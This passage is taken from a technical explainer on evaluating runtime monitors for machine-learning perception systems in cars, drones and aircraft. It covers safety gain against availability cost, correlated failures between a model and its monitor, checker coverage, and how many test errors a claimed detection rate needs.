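| 1% | 0.0058 | 0.0084 | 0.0076 |
| 10% | 0.0044 | 0.0032 | −0.0111 |

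Each row has a different best threshold. A team that can make the car's reaction gentler can therefore afford a more sensitive monitor.

### Scoring simulated drives by accidents

Guerin and colleagues tested how much the choice of returns matters, using a driving scenario in the CARLA simulator. A car drives along a city road, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car stops if its object detector, YOLOv5, finds a pedestrian within a danger zone ahead.

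The monitor had two simple checks. One raised an alarm if the contrast variation in the image fell below a threshold, because low variation can indicate fog or a blurred camera. The other checked whether detected objects moved consistently from frame to frame, since an object that suddenly appears in front of the car may be a false detection. The car stopped immediately at any alarm. The 53 test simulations, each up to 220 frames long, covered 12 kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels, most of them at several strengths.

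Guerin and colleagues scored these simulations in two ways. First, they treated each frame as a separate test, which the detector failed if it missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. Second, they counted the frames in which the car was moving and its collisions with the pedestrian.

| Basis of the score | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
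| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

The first row describes a useful monitor that removes three-quarters of the hazard and rarely interferes. In the second row, eight of the 53 drives without the monitor (15%) had accidents. The monitor prevented four of them but cut driving time by 80%.

The availability cost is much higher in the second row because each drive ended as soon as the car made an emergency stop, so one false alarm near the start cut out nearly the whole drive. If false alarms affected 6.5% of frames at random, the first would come after about 15 frames on average. The rule is harsh, because a real car could check the road and drive on, but a car that stopped every few seconds would still be impractical to use.

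The safety gain also looks weaker when compared with chance. A "monitor" that ignored the images and kept the car parked for at least four in five drives, chosen at random, would reduce availability by a similar amount. On average, it would prevent at least four in five accidents, while the real monitor prevented half. Eight accidents are too few to show that the real monitor was worse than chance, but the result gives no sign that it stopped the car at the right times.

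Other assumptions favoured the monitor. The simulated car stopped within one frame. A real car braking from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared needs about 1.7 seconds and 12 metres to stop, so some alarms that prevented a simulated collision might come too late on a road. The safety score also counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so a needless emergency stop could reduce availability but never counted as dangerous, even if it would have caused a rear-end crash in real traffic.

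### Scoring a drone by where it lands

False alarms did affect safety in another of the 2022 experiments, in which a drone has to make an emergency landing in a city because it can no longer determine its position. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, had designed the landing system and found it much safer than the default response of opening a parachute as soon as a failure is detected.

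The drone takes a photograph, reduces its resolution and uses a model to label every pixel as a building, road, car, tree, low vegetation, person or background. It then looks for circular areas that contain no pixels with forbidden labels, such as road or building, and ranks them by how hazardous their surfaces are. The monitor examines each candidate area again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel. The drone lands in the best remaining area. If none remains, it stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

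The experiment used 70 aerial photographs and five altered versions of each, with changes such as fog, motion blur and faulty pixels, making 420 images in total. Guerin and colleagues first scored the monitor on whether it rejected unsafe candidate landing sites. The safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard was 0.195. They then scored the site the drone finally chose, with and without the monitor. A site scored 0 if it contained any forbidden pixel. Otherwise, less hazardous surfaces scored higher. With this second method, the safety gain fell to 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212.

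The original hazard was 1.000 under the first method and 0.320 under the second, so the two gains can be compared only as shares of the hazard removed. That share was about 80% under the first method and 34% under the second.

The first method ignored false alarms, but rejecting a good landing site can be dangerous because there may not be another. The drone then has to use a worse site or drift down under a parachute, perhaps onto a road. Guerin and colleagues note that the safety gain can be negative in such cases. They did not calculate an availability cost because a drone making an emergency landing has no mission left to complete.

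The measured safety gain depends on the fallback as well as the monitor. If the drone had a safer fallback than a parachute, the same alarms would produce a larger gain. A team therefore can't assume the same gain in a system that responds to alarms differently, even with the same model and monitor. Guerin and colleagues also warn that a monitoring method may perform differently with another model or in another setting.

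### Comparing a monitor with random rejection

Any monitor can make the system safer by rejecting a lot of predictions, so a large safety gain doesn't show that it rejects the right ones. A monitor that rejected 20% of predictions at random would catch about 20% of the model's errors. A useful monitor has to catch more errors than that at the same rejection rate.

In their third experiment, Guerin and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and paired it with two monitors that looked for unusual image features. One monitor took these features from the classifier and the other from a separate autoencoder. They measured how well each monitor caught the classifier's errors on test images, including some with altered brightness. The autoencoder monitor had a higher safety gain than the classifier monitor (0.184 versus 0.074), but also a higher availability cost (0.304 versus 0.154).

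The apparent choice between more safety and more availability largely reflects how many images each monitor rejected. Adding a monitor's gain and cost gives the share of all images it rejected. The classifier monitor rejected 22.8% of images and caught about 23% of errors, the same as random rejection would have. The autoencoder monitor rejected 48.8% of images and caught 57% of errors, which is slightly better than chance.

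### The runway experiment of 2026

Dario and colleagues used the same three measures for their runway detector and its chain of ODD, out-of-distribution (OOD) and out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors. The system rejects an image if any of the three raises an alarm.

The model was a small version of YOLOv5 that draws a box around the runway. Dario and colleagues counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered, a stricter threshold than the 50% most applications require. If the model missed the runway or drew an incorrect box, they counted the whole image as an error. By this standard, the model got 20.2% of the 2,212 uncorrupted test images wrong.

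The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
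| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

The full chain removed about half of the hazard, but it rejected correct detections on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains. They also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

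Comparing the monitors with random rejection weakens the case for combining them, at least on uncorrupted images. The OMS monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have, while the ODD and OOD monitors did only slightly better than chance. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejected another 13% of images. About 17% of these were errors, almost the same as the error rate among all the images the other two had accepted, so rejecting the same number at random would have added about as much safety.

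The ODD monitor still has value, since its job is to enforce the limits that the designers set. But its alarms were a weak indication of whether a particular detection was wrong.

### The runway monitors on corrupted images

The OOD monitor was much more useful when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with fog, excess brightness, two types of blur and random noise, each at three strengths. It left no residual hazard in six of the 15 conditions, but it rejected every image in five of those six and 99.8% of images in the other. In the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected all of these as well as the 18.4% the model got right. This prevented undetected errors, but it also left the system with no usable runway detections.

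Within any one condition, the OOD monitor did about as well as random rejection, and sometimes slightly worse. It was useful because it rejected far more images in bad conditions than in good ones. If half the images were uncorrupted and half had heavy noise, the OOD monitor would reject about 60% of all images and catch 84% of the errors, while rejecting the same share at random would catch only 60% of them.

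The OMS monitor had the opposite weakness. On uncorrupted images, it rejected 20% of the errors and 8% of the correct detections. In the heaviest noise, it rejected 6% of the errors but 46% of the correct detections, so an alarm had become evidence that the model was right. Dario and colleagues explain that this kind of monitor depends on the model's internal processing, so whatever disturbs the model also disturbs the monitor. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines the activations behind each box the model draws, and there may be no box when noise makes the model miss the runway altogether.

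For heavy noise, the results support running the OOD monitor before the OMS monitor, but they don't show what would happen during a landing. The experiment treated each image separately, whereas an aircraft takes many images during an approach. Rejecting one image may not matter if the system accepts the next, but a long run of rejections could leave the pilots without the function at a critical moment. An evaluation of whole approaches would have to assign these cases different safety and mission returns.

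### Reactions, delays and computing time

An alarm helps only if the system can still respond usefully. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors don't investigate how the system reacts to an alarm. Engineers who design control systems often let a simpler, trusted controller take over, but this is difficult when the fault lies in perception, because few simple controllers can work without knowing what is on the road.

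Milder reactions could reduce the loss of availability. If a model can't distinguish a car from a truck, for example, the system could classify the object as a vehicle, which may be enough to keep a safe distance. It could also examine part of the scene again with a sharper sensor, much as the landing drone does. The survey notes that such sensors may take too much processing time or energy to run continuously.

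The total delay includes the time taken by the camera, the model, the monitor and the reaction. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues timed the model and monitor on a laptop processor. The table gives their times for the tests with unknown classes and the distance a car travels at 50 km/h during the total time.

| Monitor | Model (seconds per image) | Monitor (seconds per image) | Total (seconds per image) | Distance at 50 km/h | Memory for the monitor |
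|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 0.0070 | 0.2217 | 0.2288 | 3.2 m | 98.9 MB |
| Outside-the-Box variant | 0.0021 | 0.0529 | 0.0551 | 0.8 m | 6.4 MB |
| ODIN | 0.0007 | 0.0246 | 0.0254 | 0.4 m | 1.5 MB |

At 30 images per second, a system has about 0.033 seconds for each image. On this laptop, only ODIN would have kept up without skipping images. ALOOC needed the most memory because it uses a separate network for each of the 43 classes of traffic sign.

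Ferreira and colleagues considered processing times of up to 0.07 seconds fast enough for runtime use and expected that engineers could reduce them. Monitoring took about 96% of the total time, partly because the monitored network was small. If the network had taken 0.1 seconds and the Outside-the-Box variant's own time had stayed the same, the variant would have taken about 35% of the total. But some monitors run the network many times for each image, so their computing time grows with the size of the network. For example, a simple baseline that averages 50 runs with parts of the network switched off would take about 50 times as much computation as a single run.

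A team can reduce false alarms by having the car react only after several alarms in a row, but this adds further delay. At ten images per second, waiting for a third alarm adds 0.2 seconds, or almost 3 metres at 50 km/h. The wait could lower both the availability cost and the safety gain, and a test on shuffled images would show neither effect. The team therefore has to measure delay on the computer the car will use, with the model and monitor running together, and include it when estimating the returns.

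### What simulation can establish

A simulator lets a team run the same drive twice, once with the monitor and once without, and attribute any difference to the monitor. This is almost impossible on a road, because once a car has braked, no one can observe what would have happened if it had kept going. The simulator also records the exact position of every object. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes simulated driving tests that counted both the dangerous behaviour a monitor prevented and its needless interventions. In another simulation, of a taxiing aircraft, a set of monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the neural network would otherwise have steered off it.

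These comparisons apply to the simulated world. Because of the reality gap, a monitor that relies on image contrast or activations may behave differently on a real road. Simulated people also behave as programmed. Every drive in the CARLA experiment used the same scenario, a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, so the results don't cover cyclists, junctions or highways. And if a simulation contains no traffic behind the car, the team can't use it to learn how dangerous sudden braking is, however many drives they run.

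Simulation also doesn't show how often a dangerous situation occurs. Accidents happened in 15% of the unmonitored drives because the researchers had designed a dangerous scenario and damaged the images, so this figure isn't an accident rate for ordinary driving. The survey describes a method that divides risk into exposure (how often a situation occurs), severity (how bad the outcome is) and controllability (whether someone can still avoid the harm). A team could estimate exposure from records of real journeys and use simulation to help estimate the other two.

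The team can also use recorded journeys to check whether the monitor behaves differently on real images. They can run it on the stored footage, label the results and compare its misses and false alarms with those in the simulator. If the real false-alarm rate is twice the simulated rate, the simulation probably underestimates how much the monitor reduces the system's availability. Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating such evaluations periodically, because road conditions change and the model's performance can decline.

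## Failures that the model and its monitor share

Fog can make a model misread a sign and also make the monitor accept the misreading. If many of the model's errors happen in such conditions, the monitor gives less protection than its average performance suggests.

### The miss rate that counts

An undetected error requires two events: the model gets the image wrong, and the monitor stays silent. The definition of conditional probability gives the chance of both:

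P(model wrong and monitor silent) = P(model wrong) × P(monitor silent | model wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". The last factor is the miss rate on the errors this particular model makes in use. With that miss rate, the formula is exact even if the two components tend to fail together. In the running example, it gives 0.1%, as before.

The result can be badly wrong if the miss rate comes from another model's errors, from errors that testers created, or from an average over driving conditions. The invented figures below illustrate the last case.

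| Conditions | Share of images | Model's error rate | Monitor's miss rate | Undetected errors per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 22.5 |
| Fog | 10% | 5.5% | 55% | 302.5 |
| Average or total | 100% | 1% | 10% | 325 |

Multiplying the model's average error rate by the monitor's average miss rate gives 100 undetected errors per 100,000 images, but the true number is 325. The monitor misses 32.5% of the model's actual errors because it does worst in fog, which accounts for only a tenth of the images but more than half of the errors.

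More generally, let e be the model's error rate in a given set of conditions and m the monitor's miss rate there. Averaging over all conditions gives:

average of (e × m) = (average of e) × (average of m) + Cov(e, m)

The covariance, Cov(e, m), is positive if the monitor tends to do worse where the model does worse. Here it is 0.225%, which accounts for the other 225 undetected errors. It can also be negative. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the detector made more errors in heavy fog, but the out-of-distribution monitor missed a far smaller share of them. A team that tests the model and the monitor separately can't tell whether the covariance is positive or negative.

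### Checker coverage

Software engineers faced this problem before learned monitors for neural networks existed. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) studied systems in which a checker examines the output of a main program, called the primary. The checker's coverage is the probability that it raises an alarm, given that the primary has failed. Coverage is the same as recall, which is 90% in the running example.

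A checker's coverage, the share of errors it catches, depends on the program's bugs, though people often treat it as a property of the checker alone. Popov and Strigini illustrate this with a program that calculates the sine of a positive number x. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is above 1 or clearly larger than x, since no correct sine can be either. Its coverage is 100% if a bug makes the program return 1.3, but 0% if the bug instead makes it return 0.4 when the answer should be 0.8.

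A new mix of faults could therefore move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely, but they want anyone who reuses an old estimate to explain how far off it might be. Engineers can sometimes do this. When they test a computer's resistance to cosmic rays, for example, they can expose it to stronger radiation of the same type, which makes faults more frequent without changing the mix. Inserting artificial bugs into software gives no such assurance, because the real bugs may be quite different, and adding artificial fog to road-sign images has the same weakness.

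Popov and Strigini also warn against the mistake in the fog example, which is to measure coverage in each set of conditions and weight the results by how common those conditions are. Coverage also treats every output as either right or wrong, which Guerin and colleagues consider too crude for perception models.

### A monitor tested while the controller learned

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested how a safety monitor's coverage changes as the model it monitors learns. The tests used the CARLA driving simulator and a neural network that handled all the driving, from perception to steering and braking. The monitor was a conventional program with no machine learning. It tracked obstacles and estimated their relative speed using lidar, which the neural network did not use, and it triggered emergency braking if the car got too close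 to an obstacle.

The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 simulated trips, 600 at each of four traffic levels. They first ran each trip without the monitor and recorded the controller's actions, then replayed those actions with the monitor on. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so detecting an obstacle too late counted as a failure.

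The table shows the results for the default traffic level.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose slightly. The monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre at stage 2 but only about 0.17 at stage 5. On balance, the controller had learned to avoid crashes that the monitor was already preventing.

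The effect was strongest with twice as many vehicles on the road. In that traffic, the stage 5 controller alone had 26% fewer crashes than the stage 2 controller, but with the monitor it had 18% more. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Combining the stage 5 controller's crash rate with the coverage measured at stage 2 would have given a prediction of 0.107, 39% too low.

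The paper gives no margins of error. If most trips ended in a crash, the fall in coverage is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller rise in the vehicle's crash rate is less certain. The monitored car crashed less at stage 5 than at stage 1 at every traffic level, so training helped overall. Even at stage 5, the unmonitored car crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic. False alarms could not cause accidents in the experiment. Terrosi and colleagues present the results as proof that the problem can occur and don't claim to know how common it is in real vehicles.

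The monitor's coverage fell because the remaining dangerous situations were harder for it to handle. It had not learned the controller's mistakes, since it had its own sensor and used no training data.

### Retraining in the running example

Suppose engineers retrain the traffic-sign model and cut its errors from 1,000 to 200 per 100,000 images, but leave the monitor unchanged. The monitor now misses half of the model's errors, while the engineers assume it still misses 10%.

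| Per 100,000 images | Before retraining | Predicted with the old miss rate | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 900 | 180 | 100 |
| Undetected errors | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% | 50% |

If retraining cuts a model's errors from 1,000 to 200 by fixing only errors that the monitor already caught, the number of undetected errors stays the same.

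A team could reduce a monitor's coverage by retraining the model on the images that the monitor flagged, because those images include none of the errors the monitor missed. Terrosi and colleagues suggest investigating whether using a monitor's alarms in training would reduce its coverage further.

Retraining also makes each alarm less likely to be justified. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the monitor now raises 4,990 false alarms while catching 100 errors, so precision falls from 15.4% to about 2%. If the car brakes hard at every alarm, the monitor now improves safety only if one stop does less than about 2% as much harm as an undetected error. A monitor that made the car safer before retraining could therefore make it more dangerous afterward.

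### How a monitor comes to share failures

A monitor may share the model's training data, camera or internal activations. In the runway experiment, heavy noise disturbed both the detector and the monitor that examined its activations.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, adds shared clocks and shared authority to the list. If the model and its monitor share a clock that is wrong, for example, both may treat an old image as current. The survey calls on researchers to state which parts of a system they assume are independent, and to test what happens when information degrades or a handover fails.

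An alarm may depend on the component it is meant to check. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an example from an Airbus A340 flight in 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge had issued the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that device's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

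### Building a monitor that fails differently

Engineers can try to make the monitor's failures independent of the model's by training the monitor on separate data, giving it another sensor, using a different method or replacing it with a simple rule. They want independence partly because it would save a great deal of testing. If the model and monitor failed independently, a team could support a joint failure rate of one in a million by showing that each fails at most once in a thousand cases.

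Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether neural networks that classify small images fail on different images when they are built and trained differently. Even the most varied networks, which had different training data, designs and starting weights, had a correlation of about 0.60 between their failures. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images.

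If two classifiers each have an error rate p and their failures have a correlation ρ, both are wrong on this share of images:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two classifiers each have an error rate of 1% and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, both are wrong on about 0.6% of images. Multiplying the two error rates, which assumes that the errors are independent, gives only 0.01% and so underestimates the joint rate by a factor of 60. A monitor that raises an alarm when the classifiers disagree would miss errors on somewhat less than 0.6% of images, because it would miss only the cases in which both give the same wrong answer.

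Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for failing together. The penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the failures were still too correlated to allow the full reduction in test data. These were preliminary experiments on simple images, so the correlation for a real camera and lidar could be quite different.

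Developing a model and its monitor separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently, because some inputs are hard for almost any system. A sign covered in snow, for example, is hard to read whichever photographs a network was trained on. Littlewood and Rushby explain that when one component fails, the input is more likely to be difficult, so the other component is more likely to fail too.

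### Recent measurements

The largest recent measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections. In one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had chosen a wrong answer at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong answers may be more tempting than others, so this doesn't prove that the models had learned from the same material. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for which company made them.

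Kim and colleagues then had some models judge other models' answers. A judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own, so it accepted every wrong answer that the two models shared. As a result, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Using a monitor from another company may not help much. In the study by Kim and colleagues, after adjusting for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies in the first collection, and about 7 points more often in the second. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and the correlation was about the same whether the judges came from the same provider or different ones.

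Building the monitor with a different method may not prevent shared failures either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and another type of judge, called a decision model, grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The paper tested only two decision models and could not establish why the errors overlapped. Disagreement among the human graders may have contributed. In any such test, a model and a monitor that are both right will appear to fail together if the label is wrong.

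### Testing whether the difference helps

A team that adds a second monitor should check how many of the first monitor's misses it catches. Suppose each monitor catches 90% of the original model's 1,000 errors. If their misses were independent, the second would catch 90 of the 100 errors that the first missed, leaving ten undetected. If it catches only 20 of those 100, 80 remain. The team also has to count the extra false alarms, since the car now reacts to either monitor.

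The team can test whether separate training data helps by building one monitor from the model's data and another from different data, then comparing them on the same model errors at the same false-alarm rate. It can test for shared hardware faults by covering the camera, delaying its images or changing its clock, and recording whether the monitor still raises an alarm. Running the monitor with several versions of the model, as Terrosi and colleagues did, gives a rough idea of how much the monitor's coverage may change.

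### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which we can multiply probabilities without assuming that two components fail independently. They studied systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that its designers may have made no mistakes, in which case it will never fail.

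The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim the software was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor.

Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails when the system needs it, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that B fails every time A does. Then:

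P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The probability that A fails on a given use can be multiplied by the probability that B has a fault, because whether B has a fault does not change from one use to the next. Knowing that B has a fault therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail this time. Multiplying by B's failure rate instead would not be justified, because an input that defeats A may also be more likely to defeat B.

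The people assessing the system have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails in a test, for example, they may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a further probability, C, that a common problem defeats both:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

In their example, C is 0.00001, p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00002. Half of this comes from C, so improving either channel would have a limited effect. They acknowledge that assessors have little experience in estimating the probability that a channel is imperfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also stress that the simple product applies only when the second channel is so simple that it might be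 perfect.

### Why a learned monitor rarely qualifies

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to monitors, but a single missed error proves that a monitor is imperfect. The monitor in the running example missed 100, so p_B, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, is 1, and the bound is no lower than the model's own error rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90% of the errors, but the team has to establish this by testing the model and monitor together and can't use the argument from perfection.

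Even if a learned monitor has missed nothing so far, it is hard to justify claiming that it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest supporting such a claim with a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. Learned monitors usually have no precise specification, and without one the proof isn't possible.

A simple rule is a better candidate, but only for a narrow task. Engineers might be able to prove that a program never lets a car exceed 130 km/h, but that program wouldn't help if the model misread a 50 km/h sign as 80 km/h. The lidar monitor in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues had the broader task of preventing crashes, and it failed to prevent between 24% and 46% of them, depending on the controller and the traffic.

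A monitor can implement its rule perfectly and still fail because the rule is wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to regain control. Littlewood and Rushby therefore limit the claim of perfection to how well the monitor implements its rule. Engineers have to assess separately how reliably the rule indicates danger, which varies from one situation to another.

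## How many tests a claimed detection rate needs

The monitor in the running example missed 100 of the model's 1,000 errors, but it might have missed 90 or 115 of another 1,000 errors from the same roads, so the measured miss rate of 10% is only an estimate. To rely on the monitor, a safety team needs an upper bound, a miss rate that the monitor probably doesn't exceed.

### Counting errors instead of images

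A monitor can miss an error only when the model makes one, so the bound on its detection rate depends on how many independent model errors the test contains. Images that the model classifies correctly can reveal only false alarms. A test of 100,000 images with 20 errors gives the monitor only 20 opportunities to miss one.

The calculation is simplest when the monitor catches every error. If its true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches n independent errors in a row is (1 − m)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, the team needs enough errors that a monitor with a miss rate of m would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all:

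(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05

For a miss rate of 1%, the smallest n that satisfies this is 299. The last column of the table assumes that the model errs once in 1,000 images.

| Claimed miss rate | Errors needed, all caught | Labelled images needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |

The test needs roughly 3 divided by the claimed miss rate in model errors. The model in the running example errs on 1% of images, so it would take about 29,900 images to collect the 299 errors. If the model improves, testing its monitor takes more images because errors are rarer.

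A team can still claim a miss rate below 1% if the monitor misses one error in a test of 473, or two in a test of 628. The team has to choose the number of errors in the test and the number of misses allowed before the test starts. If the team extends the test whenever the monitor misses an error, a poor monitor gets several chances to pass, and the real confidence is below 95%.

### Bounds when the monitor misses some errors

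For 100 misses in 1,000 errors, the exact binomial bound is the miss rate m at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to 100) C(1000, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(1000 − i) = 0.05

Here, C(1000, i) is the number of ways to choose i errors out of 1,000. The solution is about 11.7%. If the test had contained only 100 errors and the monitor had missed ten of them, the measured miss rate would be the same, but the bound would be about 16.4%.

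Requiring more confidence also lowers the detection rate that can be claimed. In the stop-sign example by Kläs and colleagues, the monitor caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%. This result supports a claimed detection rate of only 30% at the 99.99% confidence they require, but would support about 37% at 95% confidence.

Many tools use a simpler formula for the interval, the measured rate p plus or minus a multiple of √(p(1 − p)/n). Azeem and colleagues offer it in Monitizer. It works well for 100 misses in 1,000 errors, but when there are no misses, p is 0 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the monitor never misses an error. For the miss rate, n must be the number of errors, and entering the number of images instead makes the interval far too narrow.

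### Errors that come from the same drive

These bounds assume that the errors are independent, which is unlikely if the 1,000 errors came from 50 drives with 20 errors each. A monitor that misses one error in fog will probably miss others on the same drive.

Let v be the variance of a single outcome (caught or missed), k the number of errors per drive, and ρ the correlation between two outcomes from the same drive. The number of misses in one drive has a variance of kv + k(k − 1)ρv, which is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance for independent errors. Dividing the number of errors by this factor gives the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.3:

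effective sample size = 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 149

The 1,000 errors provide about as much information as 149 independent ones. The simpler formula then gives an upper bound of about 14%, and the exact calculation, with 15 misses in 149 errors, gives about 15%.

Labelling more frames from the same drives hardly helps. With 50 drives and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many errors each drive contains. If the same 1,000 errors came from 100 drives with ten errors each, the effective sample size would be about 270.

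Correlation between test outcomes can weaken the evidence even more when a test finds no failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a safety system that must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. If the outcomes are so strongly correlated that they are all the same, a system at that limit has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run, so passing them is almost no evidence that a system meets the requirement.

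They then considered an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that they are positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, the confidence that this assessor can justify in the worst case rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. A very long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests were all easy in the same way, or that the procedure for checking results was missing failures. The team can resolve that suspicion only by investigating it, because more successes on the same kind of test would strengthen it.

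### Getting more from a limited number of labels

A team can label less data by estimating the miss rate separately for each threat, because some threats need only a loose bound. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of images and the model errs on 5% of them. Even if the monitor missed 20% of those errors, fog would add only ten undetected errors per 100,000 images. To show that the miss rate in fog is below 20%, the team needs only 14 errors, provided the monitor catches them all. The ordinary conditions that produce most of the errors need a much tighter bound.

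This approach assumes that the team knows how common each threat is and how often the model fails in it. It also requires more confidence in each bound, because with ten independent 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten, the team can use 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the number of errors needed for a 1% claim from 299 to 528 per threat.

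The team can also collect images on which the model is likely to fail. If the model errs on 10% of images at dusk, the team needs about 2,990 images, instead of 299,000, to find 299 errors. But errors at dusk may differ from those in daylight, so the team has to weight each error to restore the proportions found in use.

Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 10% of errors in use happen in fog, but 900 of the 1,000 errors in the test do. The 100 ordinary errors must then get 90% of the weight. The effective sample size is about 123, calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Oversampling is a good way to learn about fog, but most of those 900 errors add very little to the overall estimate.

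Rare-event simulation applies the same idea inside a simulator. In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous scenarios common, then weight each result by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. If a pedestrian steps out suddenly on one real drive in 10,000 but on half of the simulated drives, each simulated drive with such a pedestrian has a weight of 1/5,000. The cross-entropy method adjusts the simulated probabilities over several rounds to focus on the kinds of scenario that caused failures in earlier rounds. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that such approaches typically need validated simulation models or other detailed information. If the simulator can't produce a certain kind of failure, the estimate leaves it out, and the interval doesn't reflect the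 omission.

### Starting from what the team already believes

Bayesian methods combine test results with the confidence the team had before the test. This can save a lot of testing, but the result depends on a prior distribution, which states how likely the team considers each possible failure rate. Few teams can justify a prior in that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a certain target. Among the priors that fit this statement, it uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

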